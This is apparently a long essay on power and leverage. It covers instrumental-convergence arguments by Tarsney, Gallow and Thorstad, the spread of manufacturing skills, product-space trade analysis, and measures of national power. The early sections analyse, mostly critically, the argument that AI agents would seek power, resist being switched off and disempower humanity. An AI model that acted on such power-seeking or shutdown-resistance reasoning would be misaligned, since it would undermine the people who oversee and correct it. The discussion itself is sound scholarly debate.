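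Let L, P and C be the values she places on the library, the pool and the car park. The first committee is worth L/2 + P/3 + C/6 to her. The plan with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 is worth L/3 + P/2 + C/6, which is (L − P)/6 less. The plan with chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 is worth (L − P)/3 less than the first committee. She therefore joins the first committee if she prefers the library to the pool, and the second if she prefers the pool. The car park makes no difference, because its chance is always 1/6. A random agent is equally likely to prefer either building, so it picks each committee half the time. The second committee's extra plan doesn't make the agent more likely to join, because anyone who wants that plan would have joined without it.

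### A veto or an endorsement

Prediction becomes harder when two positions give different kinds of influence. Tarsney gives an example that works for any number of outcomes. With ten outcomes, it could be a contest between ten candidates for a job. One position lets its holder eliminate any one candidate, leaving the other nine with equal chances. Another lets its holder endorse one candidate, who then has a 3/12 chance, while each of the others has a 1/12 chance.

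Someone who would be happy with anybody except Smith should take the veto, because it guarantees her an acceptable result. The endorsement would leave Smith with one chance in twelve. But if she cares only about getting Jones appointed, she should take the endorsement, which gives Jones one chance in four, compared with one in nine under the veto.

Depending on where its values come from, a random agent could be almost certain to resemble one person or almost certain to resemble the other. Tarsney used this to prove that no ranking of all possible positions by power can predict what a random agent will tend to choose. A ranking that does predict this must leave some pairs of positions unranked, and comparing those pairs requires some knowledge of the agent's goals. States may differ in the same way, since one that mainly fears invasion wants the power to prevent a particular outcome, while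 a revolutionary state wants the power to bring one about.

Someone who could appoint any of the ten would not face this difficulty. She would need neither the veto nor the endorsement. Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is at least as good as every other position for every goal, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good.

Whether it is worth trying for is another matter. Suppose an agent values absolute power at 1 and ruin at 0, its present prospects are worth v, and an attempt at absolute power ends in ruin with probability p. The attempt pays only if

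1 − p > v

If ruin is worth 0 and absolute power is worth 1, an agent whose current prospects are worth 0.2 should accept up to an 80 per cent chance of ruin in a bid for absolute power, while an agent whose prospects are worth 0.9 should accept no more than 10 per cent. So for most comfortable people, even a fairly good chance of ruling the world would be a bad bet. Tarsney therefore expects us to learn relatively little from instrumental convergence about agents in a world like the present one, where nobody can hope for anything like absolute power, and where pursuing power is risky and may mean giving up a quiet private life.

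### Useful, pursued, and pursued at any cost

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also gave an imaginary agent random desires, and found less convergence than Bostrom had claimed. When the agent makes a single choice between two options and chance settles the rest, it is equally likely to prefer either. Biases appear when there are more options and later choices. One favours options that leave less to chance. A gamble's value is an average over many outcomes, so it tends to be middling, while a sure outcome is more likely to be very good or very bad, and therefore more likely to be the best of several options. The other biases favour keeping one's desires and having more choices later. Gallow found no general bias towards acquiring resources or improving oneself.

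Much of the apparent conflict with Tarsney seems to be about whether gaining resources means giving something up. If extra resources add options and remove none, a random agent can't lose by taking them, but if acquiring them closes off other options, the result depends on what the agent wants. Tarsney quotes Gallow's complaint that defining power as the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up makes its usefulness true by definition and therefore uninteresting. The complaint is fair for the simplest definitions but less fair for permuted inclusion, where the example of the resident and her two committees shows that a reasonable prediction can fail.

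Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, takes apart Bostrom's "therefore". He distinguishes three claims:

1. Certain things would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of agents will probably pursue those things.
3. They will probably pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad is sure that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. Many people want a salary, few would rob a bank for more, and hardly anyone seeks total control over humanity. He thinks people don't seek such control partly because most of them find it unappealing, and only partly because they expect to fail.

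He is criticizing the argument that AI systems will take over, which depends on the third claim. He thinks the theorems of Turner and colleagues don't establish that claim. An agent already trying to disempower humanity might well resist being switched off, but this doesn't show that an agent would try to disempower humanity in the first place.

He also objects to the counting of shuffles. Suppose we add a place called Dreamland, which an agent can never leave and which contains a huge number of harmless situations, such as different ways of counting sheep. By the same count, going to Dreamland is now best for most goals. The heir's monastery would also come out best if it had fifty identical cells and he could choose one. Either the danger is very easy to remove, or near-identical situations shouldn't count separately, in which case the number of situations was a poor guide to begin with.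 This is a serious objection to mere counting, but it doesn't apply to Tarsney's results for inclusion and interiority, which don't depend on how many situations there are.

Thorstad's last objection is that people don't get their values by shuffling. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone could hold the reverse values, but he couldn't easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more shuffles that favour crime without making him any more dangerous. The objection is strong where something steers people away from harmful values, as upbringing does for most. It would be weaker for a dictator's inner circle, because the dictator may have chosen its members for their lack of scruples.

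### People, firms and states

An argument about who shapes the long run doesn't depend on the third claim. It is enough that some people with very different aims pursue the same few positions of broad leverage, even if none of them wants to rule the world.

The claim that some things help with most goals applies well to people, firms and states. A bakery, a newspaper and a charity all have to pay their bills to keep operating, and nearly every government wants tax revenue and reliable information about its neighbours. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has similarly argued that actors with different values seek similar resources. In these cases, the options an actor has after gaining resources include nearly all the options it had before, since having money in the bank rules out very little.

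Holding a powerful position usually closes off other options. A woman who loves casting bells could buy more bronze if she owned an ironworks. But if she spent thirty years running it, she would lose the years she wanted to spend in the workshop.

Some people also dislike seeking power in itself. Tarsney suggests that, if we know nothing about an agent, this aversion is no more likely than an attraction, so agents could still tend towards power on balance. We know more about actual people, and could check how many turn down promotions.

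Agents can also come to value a means as an end. Thorstad mentions an AI agent trained to open chests with keys, which came to value the keys themselves and collected them while ignoring the chests. A miser similarly values money for itself. He may never use his fortune, even though money is easy to convert into other resources, so it has little influence on anything until his heirs get it.

States have a further reason to want power because other states can get in their way. In Tarsney's framework, agents don't always have to compete for power. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could have whatever topping she asked for, which gives each of them absolute power over the pizza. Governments seldom defer to each other like this. When agents want different things and won't defer, one of them can be sure of getting its way only if the others can't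 stop it. A government that wants nothing beyond its borders may therefore still need a large army or an ally that has one.

A firm's reasons for seeking power depend more on what its owners want. Owners who want the highest return may invest the profits elsewhere, and a family that likes running one restaurant may turn down a chance to run ten. Neither choice would be irrational, and no theorem about random agents rules either out.

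An actor has the strongest reason to seek broad leverage when it doesn't yet know what it will need. Someone who wants a say in his country's decisions thirty years from now can't tell whether those decisions will be about war, taxes or religion. Even if his values are completely settled, he has to plan much as if he were choosing for someone whose goals he didn't know. A stake in something useful for all three issues is therefore safer than the best possible position in one.

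## Advanced manufacturing as a source of many other capabilities

Someone who buys an ironworks because he can't tell what his country will be deciding in thirty years is betting that people who work iron well can switch to making rifles, ploughs or printing presses when the need arises. A position in manufacturing is worth far more than its present output if skill in making some goods carries over to many others, but it is only an ordinary business if gunmakers can make nothing but guns.

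### From guns to sewing machines to cars

The classic evidence for this bet comes from the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg's *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910* (1963), which followed the American firms that made machines for cutting and shaping metal. Rifles, sewing machines and bicycles have very different uses, but they are fairly similar to make because all three contain many small metal parts that must fit together accurately. Rosenberg called this "technological convergence".

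Die forging, in which a hammer forces hot metal into a shaped mould, is a simple case. The government armoury at Harper's Ferry had machines for it by 1827, Samuel Colt's superintendent improved them, and sewing-machine makers took up the method in 1856. Sewing-machine plants in both England and the United States made some of the earliest bicycles. Albert Pope made his first bicycles in 1878 in a corner of a sewing-machine works in Hartford, Connecticut.

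Bicycle bearings needed balls that were perfectly round and all the same size, which only grinding machines could produce. To shape wheel hubs, toolmakers also developed new turret lathes, which carry several cutting tools on a revolving head. Locomotive builders then used the same lathes for crankpins. When demand for bicycles fell, many manufacturers switched products again. By 1905, a good number of the works that had made only bicycles in 1900 were mainly making cars.

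Toolmakers solved a problem for one industry and then sold the solution to the next. Bresnahan (2019), in *Technological change in ICT*, applied Rosenberg's analysis to computing and found that it worked where the main customers were technical people, but not in commercial markets. Perhaps toolmakers learn most from customers who can describe their problems precisely.

### Machines, methods and people

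Machines were the easiest part of manufacturing capability to move. After the London exhibition of 1851, a British government committee went to study American manufacturers and ordered 152 metalworking machines for the armoury at Enfield, according to the magazine Invention & Technology. If machines had been all that mattered, anyone with enough money could have bought the capability, and existing manufacturers would have had no special advantage.

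But the buyers usually needed people as well. The sewing-machine firm Wheeler and Wilson built about 2,700 machines by hand in its first three years. In 1856 it hired three machinists from firearms companies, who introduced gauges and devices for holding the work, which made nearly all the parts interchangeable (Financial History, 2023). The firm made almost 4,600 machines the next year. Its rival Singer hired a mechanic with similar experience in 1863 but took another 17 years to reach interchangeable parts. By then Singer was selling half a million machines a year, which Financial History attributes more to its marketing. So the skill could take a long time to establish even after a firm hired the right person, and a firm could do extremely well without it.

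The best record of where such people went comes from Brown and Sharpe, a Rhode Island firm that made clocks and measuring instruments, then sewing machines, and then the machine tools that made it famous. Thomson (2010), in *Understanding Machine Tool Development in the United States*, identified 106 of its prominent workers. Almost 70 per cent of them left, and they went on to work at 91 other firms, which made cars, tractors, cranes, guns, boilers and shoe machinery, among other things. The figures show that able people could use what they had learned at Brown and Sharpe in many other industries. Ordinary machinists may have fared differently, since most of the names came from a list the company had drawn up out of pride in its former employees.

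That ability had wide scope, but Brown and Sharpe didn't own it, and most of the benefit went to the workers who left. The firm complained about rivals who hired its workers away, and it used only about a tenth of the patents that the leavers took out. Former workers often became customers, and in 1902 the firms that employed them bought about 8 per cent of the machine tools Brown and Sharpe sold at home. Those sales were a decent return on a training programme, but they didn't amount to influence over the car industry.

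During the American Civil War, the skills also moved back into gunmaking. In *The Continuity of Wartime Innovation*, Thomson (2008) described builders of textile machinery and printing presses who began making firearms or the machines for producing them. The Providence Tool Company, a hardware maker, knew nothing about gunmaking when it started, but two years later it was making virtually every part of a rifle. It had a good deal of help, since its superintendent, Frederick Howe, had invented turret lathes at a private armoury, and contractors could get patterns and advice from the government's Springfield Armory. Thomson distinguishes universal knowledge, such as a machinist's, which people can use in many industries, from knowledge specific to one industry, which is hard to use elsewhere.

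The original skills had been slow and expensive to develop. Trebat (2025) points out in *Money, the market, and the military origins of the American System* that almost all the basic machines for making interchangeable parts came from government-backed arms manufacture between 1810 and 1840, and that other industries adopted them only after decades of refinement. French gunmakers had achieved impressive results with hand tools by the early 1780s, but progress stalled when official support weakened after the Revolution.

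Trebat argues against economists who credit the new manufacturing methods to high wages and eager consumers, and the dates support him. Government orders explain why the methods began with guns, but they explain less well why the methods later suited sewing machines. The delay before these later uses is discouraging for someone seeking broad leverage. An investor who bought an armoury in 1820 for its future uses would have been right about them, but would probably have died before the investment paid off.

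### A map of 775 products

Rosenberg's history follows manufacturers who succeeded in moving from one product to another. Gunmakers who tried to make something else and failed left less evidence, so we can't use his history to estimate how often such moves succeed. *The Product Space Conditions the Development of Nations* (Hidalgo, Klinger and colleagues, 2007) looked for an answer in world trade records for 775 products.

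They couldn't observe skills directly, so they inferred them from exports. Economists say that a country has a "revealed comparative advantage" in a product if that product makes up a larger share of the country's exports than of world exports. Hidalgo and colleagues reasoned that if two products need similar capabilities, the same countries will tend to have an advantage in both. They measured the proximity of products i and j as

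φ(i, j) = min{P(i | j), P(j | i)}

Here P(i | j) is the share of countries with an advantage in j that also have one in i. Suppose 20 countries have an advantage in shirts, 10 in umbrellas and 8 in both. Then P(umbrellas | shirts) is 8/20, or 0.4, and P(shirts | umbrellas) is 8/10, or 0.8. The proximity is the smaller number, 0.4. Taking the smaller number prevents a rare product from looking close to everything its one or two exporters happen to sell.

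Most products were far apart, with 65 per cent of the proximities below 0.2. The researchers drew the products as a network, which had a dense core of metal products, machinery and chemicals. Fishing, farming, mining and garments lay towards the edge, and electronics formed a large cluster of its own. Rich countries specialised in the core, while sub-Saharan Africa exported few kinds of goods, all of them far from the core.

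A country exports many things at once, so Hidalgo and colleagues needed a way to say how near its whole range of exports was to a new product j. They called this density:

ω(j) = Σ x(i)φ(i, j) / Σ φ(i, j)

Both sums run over the other products, and x(i) is 1 if the country has an advantage in product i and 0 if it doesn't. For example, the new product might be a water pump, and the only other products might be valves, wire and bananas, with proximities to pumps of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The proximities add up to 1, so a country that exports only valves has a density of 0.6 around pumps. One that exports only bananas has a density of 0.1, and one that exports both has 0.7.

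The researchers then checked whether countries had gained an advantage by 1995 in products they barely exported in 1990. For 79 per cent of products, the countries that entered had a higher average density than the countries that didn't. The chance of entering within five years was almost zero if the country's nearest existing export had a proximity of 0.1, and about 15 per cent if it had a proximity of 0.8. Entry was therefore much more likely for countries that already exported a very close relative of the product, but even they failed to enter within five years about 85 per cent of the time.

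Hidalgo and colleagues simulated where many small moves might lead. In each round, a country gained every product whose proximity to one of its existing exports was above a fixed threshold. They showed results for South Korea, which already had some products in the core, and Chile, which was further out.

| Proximity needed for a move | South Korea | Chile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.55 | Reaches the core quickly | Reaches the core, but much more slowly |
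| 0.60 | Fills the core after four rounds | Spreads very slowly |
| 0.65 | Slowly gains a few products near machinery and electronics | Gains nothing |

The simulation leaves out governments, wages and wars, and its result depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.55, most countries eventually reached the most sophisticated goods, but at 0.65 the gap between rich and poor countries hardly changed. Hidalgo and colleagues report that most actual moves used links of 0.6 or more, which is close to the threshold at which the simulation's result changes.

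### Does one skill lead to the next?

Switzerland exports both watches and medicines, but this may be because both industries benefit from the same schools, courts and savings, rather than because skill in watchmaking helps with chemistry. Hidalgo and colleagues deliberately left open why the same countries tend to export certain pairs of products. The products may need similar institutions, infrastructure, physical factors or technology, or some mixture of these. The reason doesn't matter to someone who only wants to forecast exports. It does matter to someone who buys an ironworks to gain other capabilities, because those capabilities may depend on institutions, such as courts, that he can't buy.

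Density in 1990 came before entry in 1995, but so did the schools and courts, so the order of events doesn't settle whether density caused entry. Density also rises with the number of products a country exports, so a country that exports hundreds of products will have fairly high density around nearly every product. Part of the 79 per cent result could therefore mean only that countries that already export many products tend to add more.

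*The Theory of Economic Complexity* (Hidalgo and Stojkoski, 2025) helps show how a dense core could arise without any skill passing between industries. It builds on an older model in which making a product takes several steps, and a country's output is its chances of succeeding at each step multiplied together. Suppose one country succeeds at any step with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.8. They are nearly equal at making a one-step product. For a ten-step product, the first country scores 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and the second 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. A country that is slightly better at every step is therefore about three times as good at making any ten-step product, so the same few countries will export many different complicated products.

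In Hidalgo and Stojkoski's own version of the model, each country has some probability of possessing each capability, and each product has some probability of requiring it. A dense core appears when countries with a lot of one capability tend to have a lot of the others. A different arrangement produces a ring, the shape researchers find when they map fields of science. Because the capabilities can be skills, institutions or infrastructure, the model explains the shape of the map but doesn't show what a prospective owner should buy.

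In the same model, the most capable economies concentrate on complex goods and so export fewer kinds of things than slightly less capable ones, which is a reason not to judge a country's abilities by counting its exports. Hidalgo and Stojkoski cite Singapore, Switzerland and Finland as small, somewhat specialised economies that score highly on the economic complexity index. The index rates a country by the average complexity of its products, and a product by the average complexity of the countries that specialise in it. Critics have called it ad hoc, understandably, since the definition is circular. Hidalgo and Stojkoski answer that in their model the index rises with a country's stock of capabilities, even when more than half of the capabilities are random. That is a decent defence of the index as a measure of how much a country can do, but the index can't show whether skill in machinery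 was the cause.

Capabilities may also be less general than a single ranking suggests. In *Across Time and (Product) Space*, Huang and Chen (2025) object to models that treat all capabilities as alike, because different classes of product require different capabilities. In their model, some capabilities combine more readily than others, and it reproduces the typical shape of the product map found in data on 216 countries and about 5,000 products. If they are right, skill in making machinery mostly leads to similar products. But they also cite studies that found countries and regions moving into products not closely related to what they already made.

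Electric cars make a good test because the skills that car makers needed changed quickly. *Predicting the Emergence of the EV Industry* (Ledebur, Bartuska and colleagues, 2025) examines which countries gained an export advantage in twelve electric-vehicle products between 2012 and 2023. It controls for how much of each product a country already exported and how many different products it exported competitively, since density might otherwise just reflect a long export list. Its main measure counts indirect as well as direct links in the network. A country one standard deviation closer to these products had 52 per cent higher odds of gaining an advantage, which would raise a 10 per cent chance to about 14 per cent.

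A simpler measure, which averaged a product's proximity to everything the country already exported and gave more weight to complex products, showed no significant link with success in electric vehicles. Averaging may partly explain this. In the pump example, a valve exporter that starts selling bananas sees its average proximity to pumps fall from 0.6 to 0.35, even though it knows as much about valves as before. Still, the result depends on how one measures closeness, which is a little worrying.

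Ledebur and colleagues did not control for national wealth or the quality of institutions, and they only suppose that the relationship is causal. If it is, a new strength in vehicles would bring the European Union five times as many new electric-vehicle strengths as the average relevant sector would. For China, which already exports a wide range of goods, the ratio is only 1.6. The European estimate for aircraft and spacecraft was negative. Aircraft are among the most advanced manufactured goods, so being advanced evidently isn't enough to make a skill useful in related sectors.

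The distances between skills can also change. The Chinese company BYD started out making batteries, which would have been little help in making cars when the engine was the hard part. In late 2024 it overtook Tesla as the largest maker of electric vehicles. Ledebur and colleagues mapped 917 car components and found that 265 belong only in cars with combustion engines and 78 only in electric ones. The two groups form separate clusters, which suggests that they need different skills. An engine maker can therefore lose much of its advantage without getting any worse at making engines. Someone who invests in manufacturing for its future uses has to guess which skills will be close to each other in thirty years, because trade data only show which are close now.

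Some countries have jumped much further. Hyundai was mainly a construction company when it began building ships in the early 1970s, using foreign designs and loans and backed by the South Korean government. Costa Rica, long known for bananas and coffee, began exporting microprocessors in the late 1990s because Intel built a plant there. Intel brought the designs, equipment and customers, and in 2014 it announced that it would move the assembly work to Asia. Cases like these show that money and a determined government or company can make up for missing relatedness, at least for a while, but not how often such attempts fail. Rosenberg's chain has the same problem.

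The history is better evidence than the trade data that skills move between industries, because we can name the machinists who carried them. The trade data show more clearly that these moves are usually between similar industries. Together they make it likely that a strong machinery industry helps a country enter a fair number of other industries. The owner of a single firm can count on much less, since his best people can leave and he may have no use for most of what they know.

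### A factory that can make almost anything

Some engineers have described a technology that would come close to letting one factory make a pump, a medicine or a solar panel equally well. It is called atomically precise manufacturing, the assembly of materials with atomic precision, and the engineer Eric Drexler has argued that it could bring "radical abundance". It doesn't exist yet, and some nanotechnology researchers, such as the chemist Richard Smalley, have doubted that it is feasible. Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, think it may be feasible, because living cells already build proteins in this way and scanning tunnelling microscopes can move single atoms into place. Both examples are still very far from a machine that could make large, complex products such as refrigerators.

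Umbrello and Baum expect such a technology to spread through many fields at once, as computers did, and they discuss its possible effects on wealth, the environment, war, surveillance, computing and space travel. Owning it would seem to give broader leverage than any other position in manufacturing, though the owner would still need things that the technology can't supply.

Let F be the number of pumps the factory could assemble in a day, E the energy available, e the energy each pump takes, M the supply of copper and m the copper in each pump. Then daily output is

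Q = min(F, E/e, M/m)

If a factory can assemble 10,000 pumps a day but has only enough energy for 2,000 and enough copper for 500, its owner gets 500 pumps a day. Making the factory ten times faster, or using it to build more factories, would not increase that number. To make more pumps, he has to buy more copper, and whoever owns the copper mine can charge him a high price.

A manufacturer can escape dependence on a mine owner if it can redesign its product to use a different material. Rearranging atoms may allow iron to replace copper, although it can't turn one element into the other. Umbrello and Baum report a proposal to make solar cells from abundant materials such as iron and sulphur instead of rare ones such as gallium and indium. Cheap solar cells would in turn relieve the shortage of energy, though they would need land.

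Designs are harder to replace. A machine that can assemble any molecule doesn't help someone who doesn't know which molecule cures the disease, and finding out may take years of trials, since researchers have to wait to see how patients respond. If the designs are easy to copy, rivals with similar factories can make the same goods and push the price down to little more than the cost of materials and energy. If the designs are hard to copy, the designer may have more influence than the factory's owner.

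The owner also needs people who want what he makes. Umbrello and Baum expect only modest benefits from the extra material wealth, partly because another dollar's worth of goods matters less to someone who is already rich. By offering water pumps, he could probably gain a great deal of influence over people without clean water, but little over people who already have good plumbing.

Much would depend on who else had such a factory. In Walzer's terms, the technology could be dominant without being a monopoly, and if millions of people held it, none of them might have much power over the rest. Umbrello and Baum worry that licence fees and restrictions could keep it within one class, or that an authoritarian government could use it to oppress people. In either case, the owner's leverage would rest on laws or force that keep other people out, and owning the factory would not give the owner control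 over the courts.

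## Whether an industrial lead becomes military and political power

Factory owners depend on a state to protect their property, and the state needs the guns and ships that factories make to defend itself against other states. A country that leads the world in manufacturing therefore seems well placed to win wars, and to get its way on other matters because others know it could win one. If that were reliably true, an industrial lead would be one of the broadest sources of leverage.

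To get from factories to influence, a government has to turn production into revenue, revenue into arms, and arms into control over what other people do. The first two steps come down to multiplication. Let Y be the country's output, t the share that the government collects, m the share of its revenue that it spends on its forces, and k the useful military strength that each unit of money buys. Its strength is then

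A = Y × t × m × k

Suppose k is 1 everywhere. A country with an output of 100 that collects 5 per cent and spends half of that on its forces has a strength of 2.5. A country with an output of 30 that collects 20 per cent and also spends half has a strength of 3.

### Where the chain breaks

In 1890 the United States was one of the world's two largest manufacturers. It had 39,000 soldiers and sailors, while Italy had 284,000, according to figures in the historian Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987). The American government had revenue, but the sociologist Theda Skocpol found that more than a quarter of federal spending between 1880 and 1910 went on pensions, mostly for Civil War veterans and their families. Americans also had little reason to want a bigger army, because they had no dangerous neighbours.

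Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, points out that corruption, cost overruns and veterans' pensions all raise military spending without adding any capability. A single year's budget also leaves out the weapons a country bought earlier and still has.

Turning arms into control is the least predictable step. In 1863 the British prime minister, Lord Palmerston, warned that anyone who attacked Denmark would not be fighting Denmark alone. Prussia and Austria attacked the next year and took the duchies of Schleswig and Holstein, and Britain did not fight. Britain produced about a fifth of the world's manufactured goods and had the strongest navy, but it had a small army and no ally on the continent willing to fight.

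### Kennedy's long view

Kennedy thought these breaks matter less over several decades. He argued that the rank of the great powers has tended to follow their relative productive strength, usually after a delay, and that the side with more productive strength has won long wars between coalitions. He allowed for geography, morale and generalship, but expected them to matter less as a war went on.

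He relied on estimates by the economic historian Paul Bairoch, which give each country's share of world manufacturing output, in per cent:

| Year | Britain | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1800 | 4.3 | 0.8 | 33.3 |
| 1830 | 9.5 | 2.4 | 29.8 |
| 1860 | 19.9 | 7.2 | 19.7 |
| 1880 | 22.9 | 14.7 | 12.5 |
| 1900 | 18.5 | 23.6 | 6.2 |
| 1928 | 9.9 | 39.3 | 3.4 |
| 1953 | 8.4 | 44.7 | 2.3 |

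The American figures fit his account well. The United States produced about $4.5 billion worth of arms in 1941 and about $37.5 billion worth in 1943, both in 1944 prices. The 1943 total was roughly twice that of Germany and Japan together. So the small army of 1890 showed only that the United States had not yet put its industry to military use.

War and military spending also affect industrial strength. The American share was so high in 1953 partly because the Second World War had wrecked factories in Europe and Japan. Kennedy also argued that a great power with too many commitments may spend so much on defending them that it invests too little at home, which can weaken the production that pays for its arms. He called this "imperial overstretch".

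In 1830 China manufactured about three times as much as Britain, yet in 1842, after losing the first Opium War, it had to cede Hong Kong and open five ports to British trade. Households and small workshops made much of China's cloth and other goods by hand. By Bairoch's estimates, Britain already manufactured about four times as much per person. A country's share of world output can therefore be a poor guide to its strength when most of that output goes to keeping a large population clothed and fed.

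### Who gains from a new technology

Industrial leads come and go, so anyone who wants to share in the next one needs to know where it will come from. A common answer, which the political scientists George Modelski and William Thompson developed in detail, is that a country rises by dominating a new, fast-growing industry, or "leading sector". On this view, the country sells the new goods at high profits until rivals catch up, and those profits pay for its navy.

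The political scientist Jeffrey Ding disagrees in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He thinks the gains go mainly to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology through its whole economy. A general-purpose technology is one that many industries use, that keeps improving and that leads to further inventions in those industries. If a new industry that makes up 4 per cent of an economy doubles its productivity, total output rises by about 4 per cent. A technology that makes firms 10 per cent more productive, but reaches firms that produce 80 per cent of output, raises total output by about 8 per cent.

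Ding tested the two explanations on three industrial revolutions. For the first, from about 1780 to 1840, Ding gives less weight to cotton, Britain's spectacular new industry, than to iron machinery and the many British mechanics who could install, adapt and repair it. The machinery took decades to spread to other trades. France had excellent scientists and elite engineering schools, but fewer people with ordinary mechanical skills.

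In the second industrial revolution, from about 1870 to 1914, Germany came to dominate synthetic dyes and was very strong in electrical goods. But the United States became the most productive economy, contrary to the theory that the country ahead in leading sectors will be. Ding attributes this to the spread of interchangeable parts and the machine tools for making them, which had passed from gunmakers to makers of sewing machines and bicycles. American colleges had also begun to train large numbers of mechanical engineers. Electricity was a general-purpose technology too, but factories took so long to reorganise around it that most of its effect on productivity came after 1914.

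Japan provides the most recent test. Wellisz recalls in *Tomorrow's Electricity* (2024) that American officials in the 1980s feared Japan's dominance in consumer electronics and semiconductors would make it the leading economy. By the end of that decade, Japanese firms sold about half of the world's semiconductors. In 1987, Kennedy also expected Japan to keep rising. But the economists Fumio Hayashi and Edward Prescott estimated that growth in Japan's total factor productivity, the output it got from a given amount of labour and capital, fell from 2.4 per cent a year in 1983–1991 to 0.2 per cent in 1991–2000. Ding's explanation is that American firms in many industries made better use of computers, helped by a large supply of software engineers. Japan's property and stock markets also crashed around 1990, so it is hard to say how much of the slowdown came from slow adoption of computers.

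Three cases whose outcomes are already known can't settle the matter, and each has other explanations. The economic historian Gavin Wright, for example, credits much of America's manufacturing success before 1914 to its abundant coal, iron and oil. Still, Germany and Japan are hard to explain with the leading-sector account, because both had the industries that should have brought leadership and neither gained it.

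Ding's claim is narrower than his title may suggest. In an interview with ECIPE (2025), a think tank in Brussels, he said he was trying to explain how Britain came to lead in productivity and economic efficiency, not to give a full account of its rise as a great power. His evidence is therefore about production, the first step in the chain, and a leading sector could still matter at a later step. Germany's chemical industry, for example, hadn't made it the most productive economy, but it kept the country in the First World War. When the British blockade cut off Chilean nitrates, German chemical firms made a substitute from nitrogen in the air, without which the army would have run short of explosives.

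The two explanations also have different consequences for anyone who wants broad leverage. A few owners can control a leading sector, as a few firms controlled German dyes, but nobody can own the skills of mechanics in the same way. Brown and Sharpe found this when most of its prominent workers left. A government can help create such skills by paying for schools, though it may wait decades for the benefit. If Ding is right, what most raises a country's productivity is hard for any one person to control.

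### What is left after the bills

China's defeat in 1842 suggests counting only the resources a government can spare, which the usual measures don't do. One of these is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. When Nigeria revised its statistics in 2014, its recorded GDP rose by 89 per cent, but, as Kitchen remarks, no serious scholar concluded that the country had become almost twice as powerful. Another common measure, the Composite Index of National Capability, averages a country's shares of six world totals: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. On this index China had about 20 per cent of the world's capability in 2007 and the United States about 14, though very few people then thought China was stronger. Tellis (2000), in *Measuring national power in the postindustrial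 age*, notes that some aggregate measures had ranked the Soviet Union and Iraq as significant powers. The Soviet Union later broke up, and Iraq lost a war over Kuwait in six weeks.

The political scientist Michael Beckley wants analysts to subtract. Beckley, in *The Power of Nations* (2018), argues that a country's power depends on its net resources, meaning its assets minus its liabilities. A poor country with a huge population uses up most of what it produces in feeding and policing its people. Nobody has good records of these costs going back two centuries, so he used a rough substitute, which is GDP multiplied by GDP per person:

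Net resources ≈ GDP × (GDP / population)

If two countries have the same GDP and one has four times as many people, the more populous one gets a quarter of the other's score. The economic historian Angus Maddison put China's GDP in 1870 at almost twice Britain's, but British GDP per person was about six times as high, so Britain's score was roughly three times China's.

Beckley compared this measure with GDP and the composite index in two ways. He studied long rivalries in which one country had more gross resources and the other had more net resources, such as those between Britain and China and between the United States and the Soviet Union. He also examined wars and militarised disputes over about two centuries, and found that the country ahead on his measure won more often than the country ahead on either of the other two.

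Most of the evidence in such a comparison comes from a small part of the sample, because every measure predicts the same winner when one country is both bigger and richer than its opponent. If that were so in 80 wars out of 100, the whole difference in success would come from the other 20. The substitute also probably predicts the wrong winner in the first Opium War, which best illustrates the problem. On Maddison's estimates, China's score was still about twice Britain's in 1820, and it was probably still higher when the war began in 1839.

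Even so, wealth per person seems to help armies fight. Beckley (2010) examined claims that democracy, Western culture and other non-material advantages explain why some states get more fighting power from their resources. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2010), none of these advantages explained differences in military power once he held GDP per person constant, and democracy seemed to make countries weaker. Democracies had done well in war because most were rich. Beckley treats the American defeat in Vietnam as an exception.

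Kitchen, like Baldwin, would object to any single measure of national power. He and Beckley can both be largely right, because a measure may predict the winners of wars fairly well on average and still be a bad guide to the next war.

For China today, the answer depends heavily on how one converts its currency. World Bank figures for 2024 give the United States about ten times China's score on Beckley's measure at market exchange rates, but about two and a half times after adjusting for lower Chinese prices. Beckley's book *Unrivaled* (2018) argues at length for American superiority, and ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled* quotes his claim that the cost of propping up loss-making companies and looking after a fifth of humanity erodes China's stocks of wealth. His claim may well be true, but the fourfold difference between the two conversions makes it hard to say how far ahead the United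 States is.

### Why the poorer continent had better guns

Gunpowder came from China, and armies all over Europe and Asia used it skilfully, but by the 1700s Europeans had the best guns. In Caltech Magazine's *The Power of Gunpowder* (2016), the economic historian Philip Hoffman describes western Europe in the early Middle Ages as poor and politically weak, and says its main long-distance trade was a slave trade run by Vikings. Historians often attribute Europe's later lead to competition between its states. In *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* (2012), Hoffman argues that competition alone can't explain it, and models war as a tournament.

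Two rulers can fight over a prize worth P, which might be territory or glory. Entering costs each of them a fixed amount b, for a basic army or fleet. Each then chooses how much military effort z to make, at a cost of c per unit. This cost includes the political trouble of raising taxes, so a ruler whose subjects resist taxation has a high c. The first ruler's chance of winning is his share of the total effort, z₁/(z₁ + z₂). If both fight and each makes his best choice, the total effort is

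Z = P / (c₁ + c₂)

and the first ruler's expected gain is

P × (c₂ / (c₁ + c₂))² − b

The second ruler's gain has c₁ on top instead. A ruler stays out if his gain would be negative. With a prize of 100 and a fixed cost of 10, three pairs of rulers turn out quite differently:

| Costs per unit of effort | Weaker side's gain from fighting | What happens | Total effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 1 | 15 | Both fight hard | 50 |
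| 5 and 5 | 15 | Both fight, but cheaply | 10 |
| 1 and 4 | −6 | The weaker side stays out | 0 |

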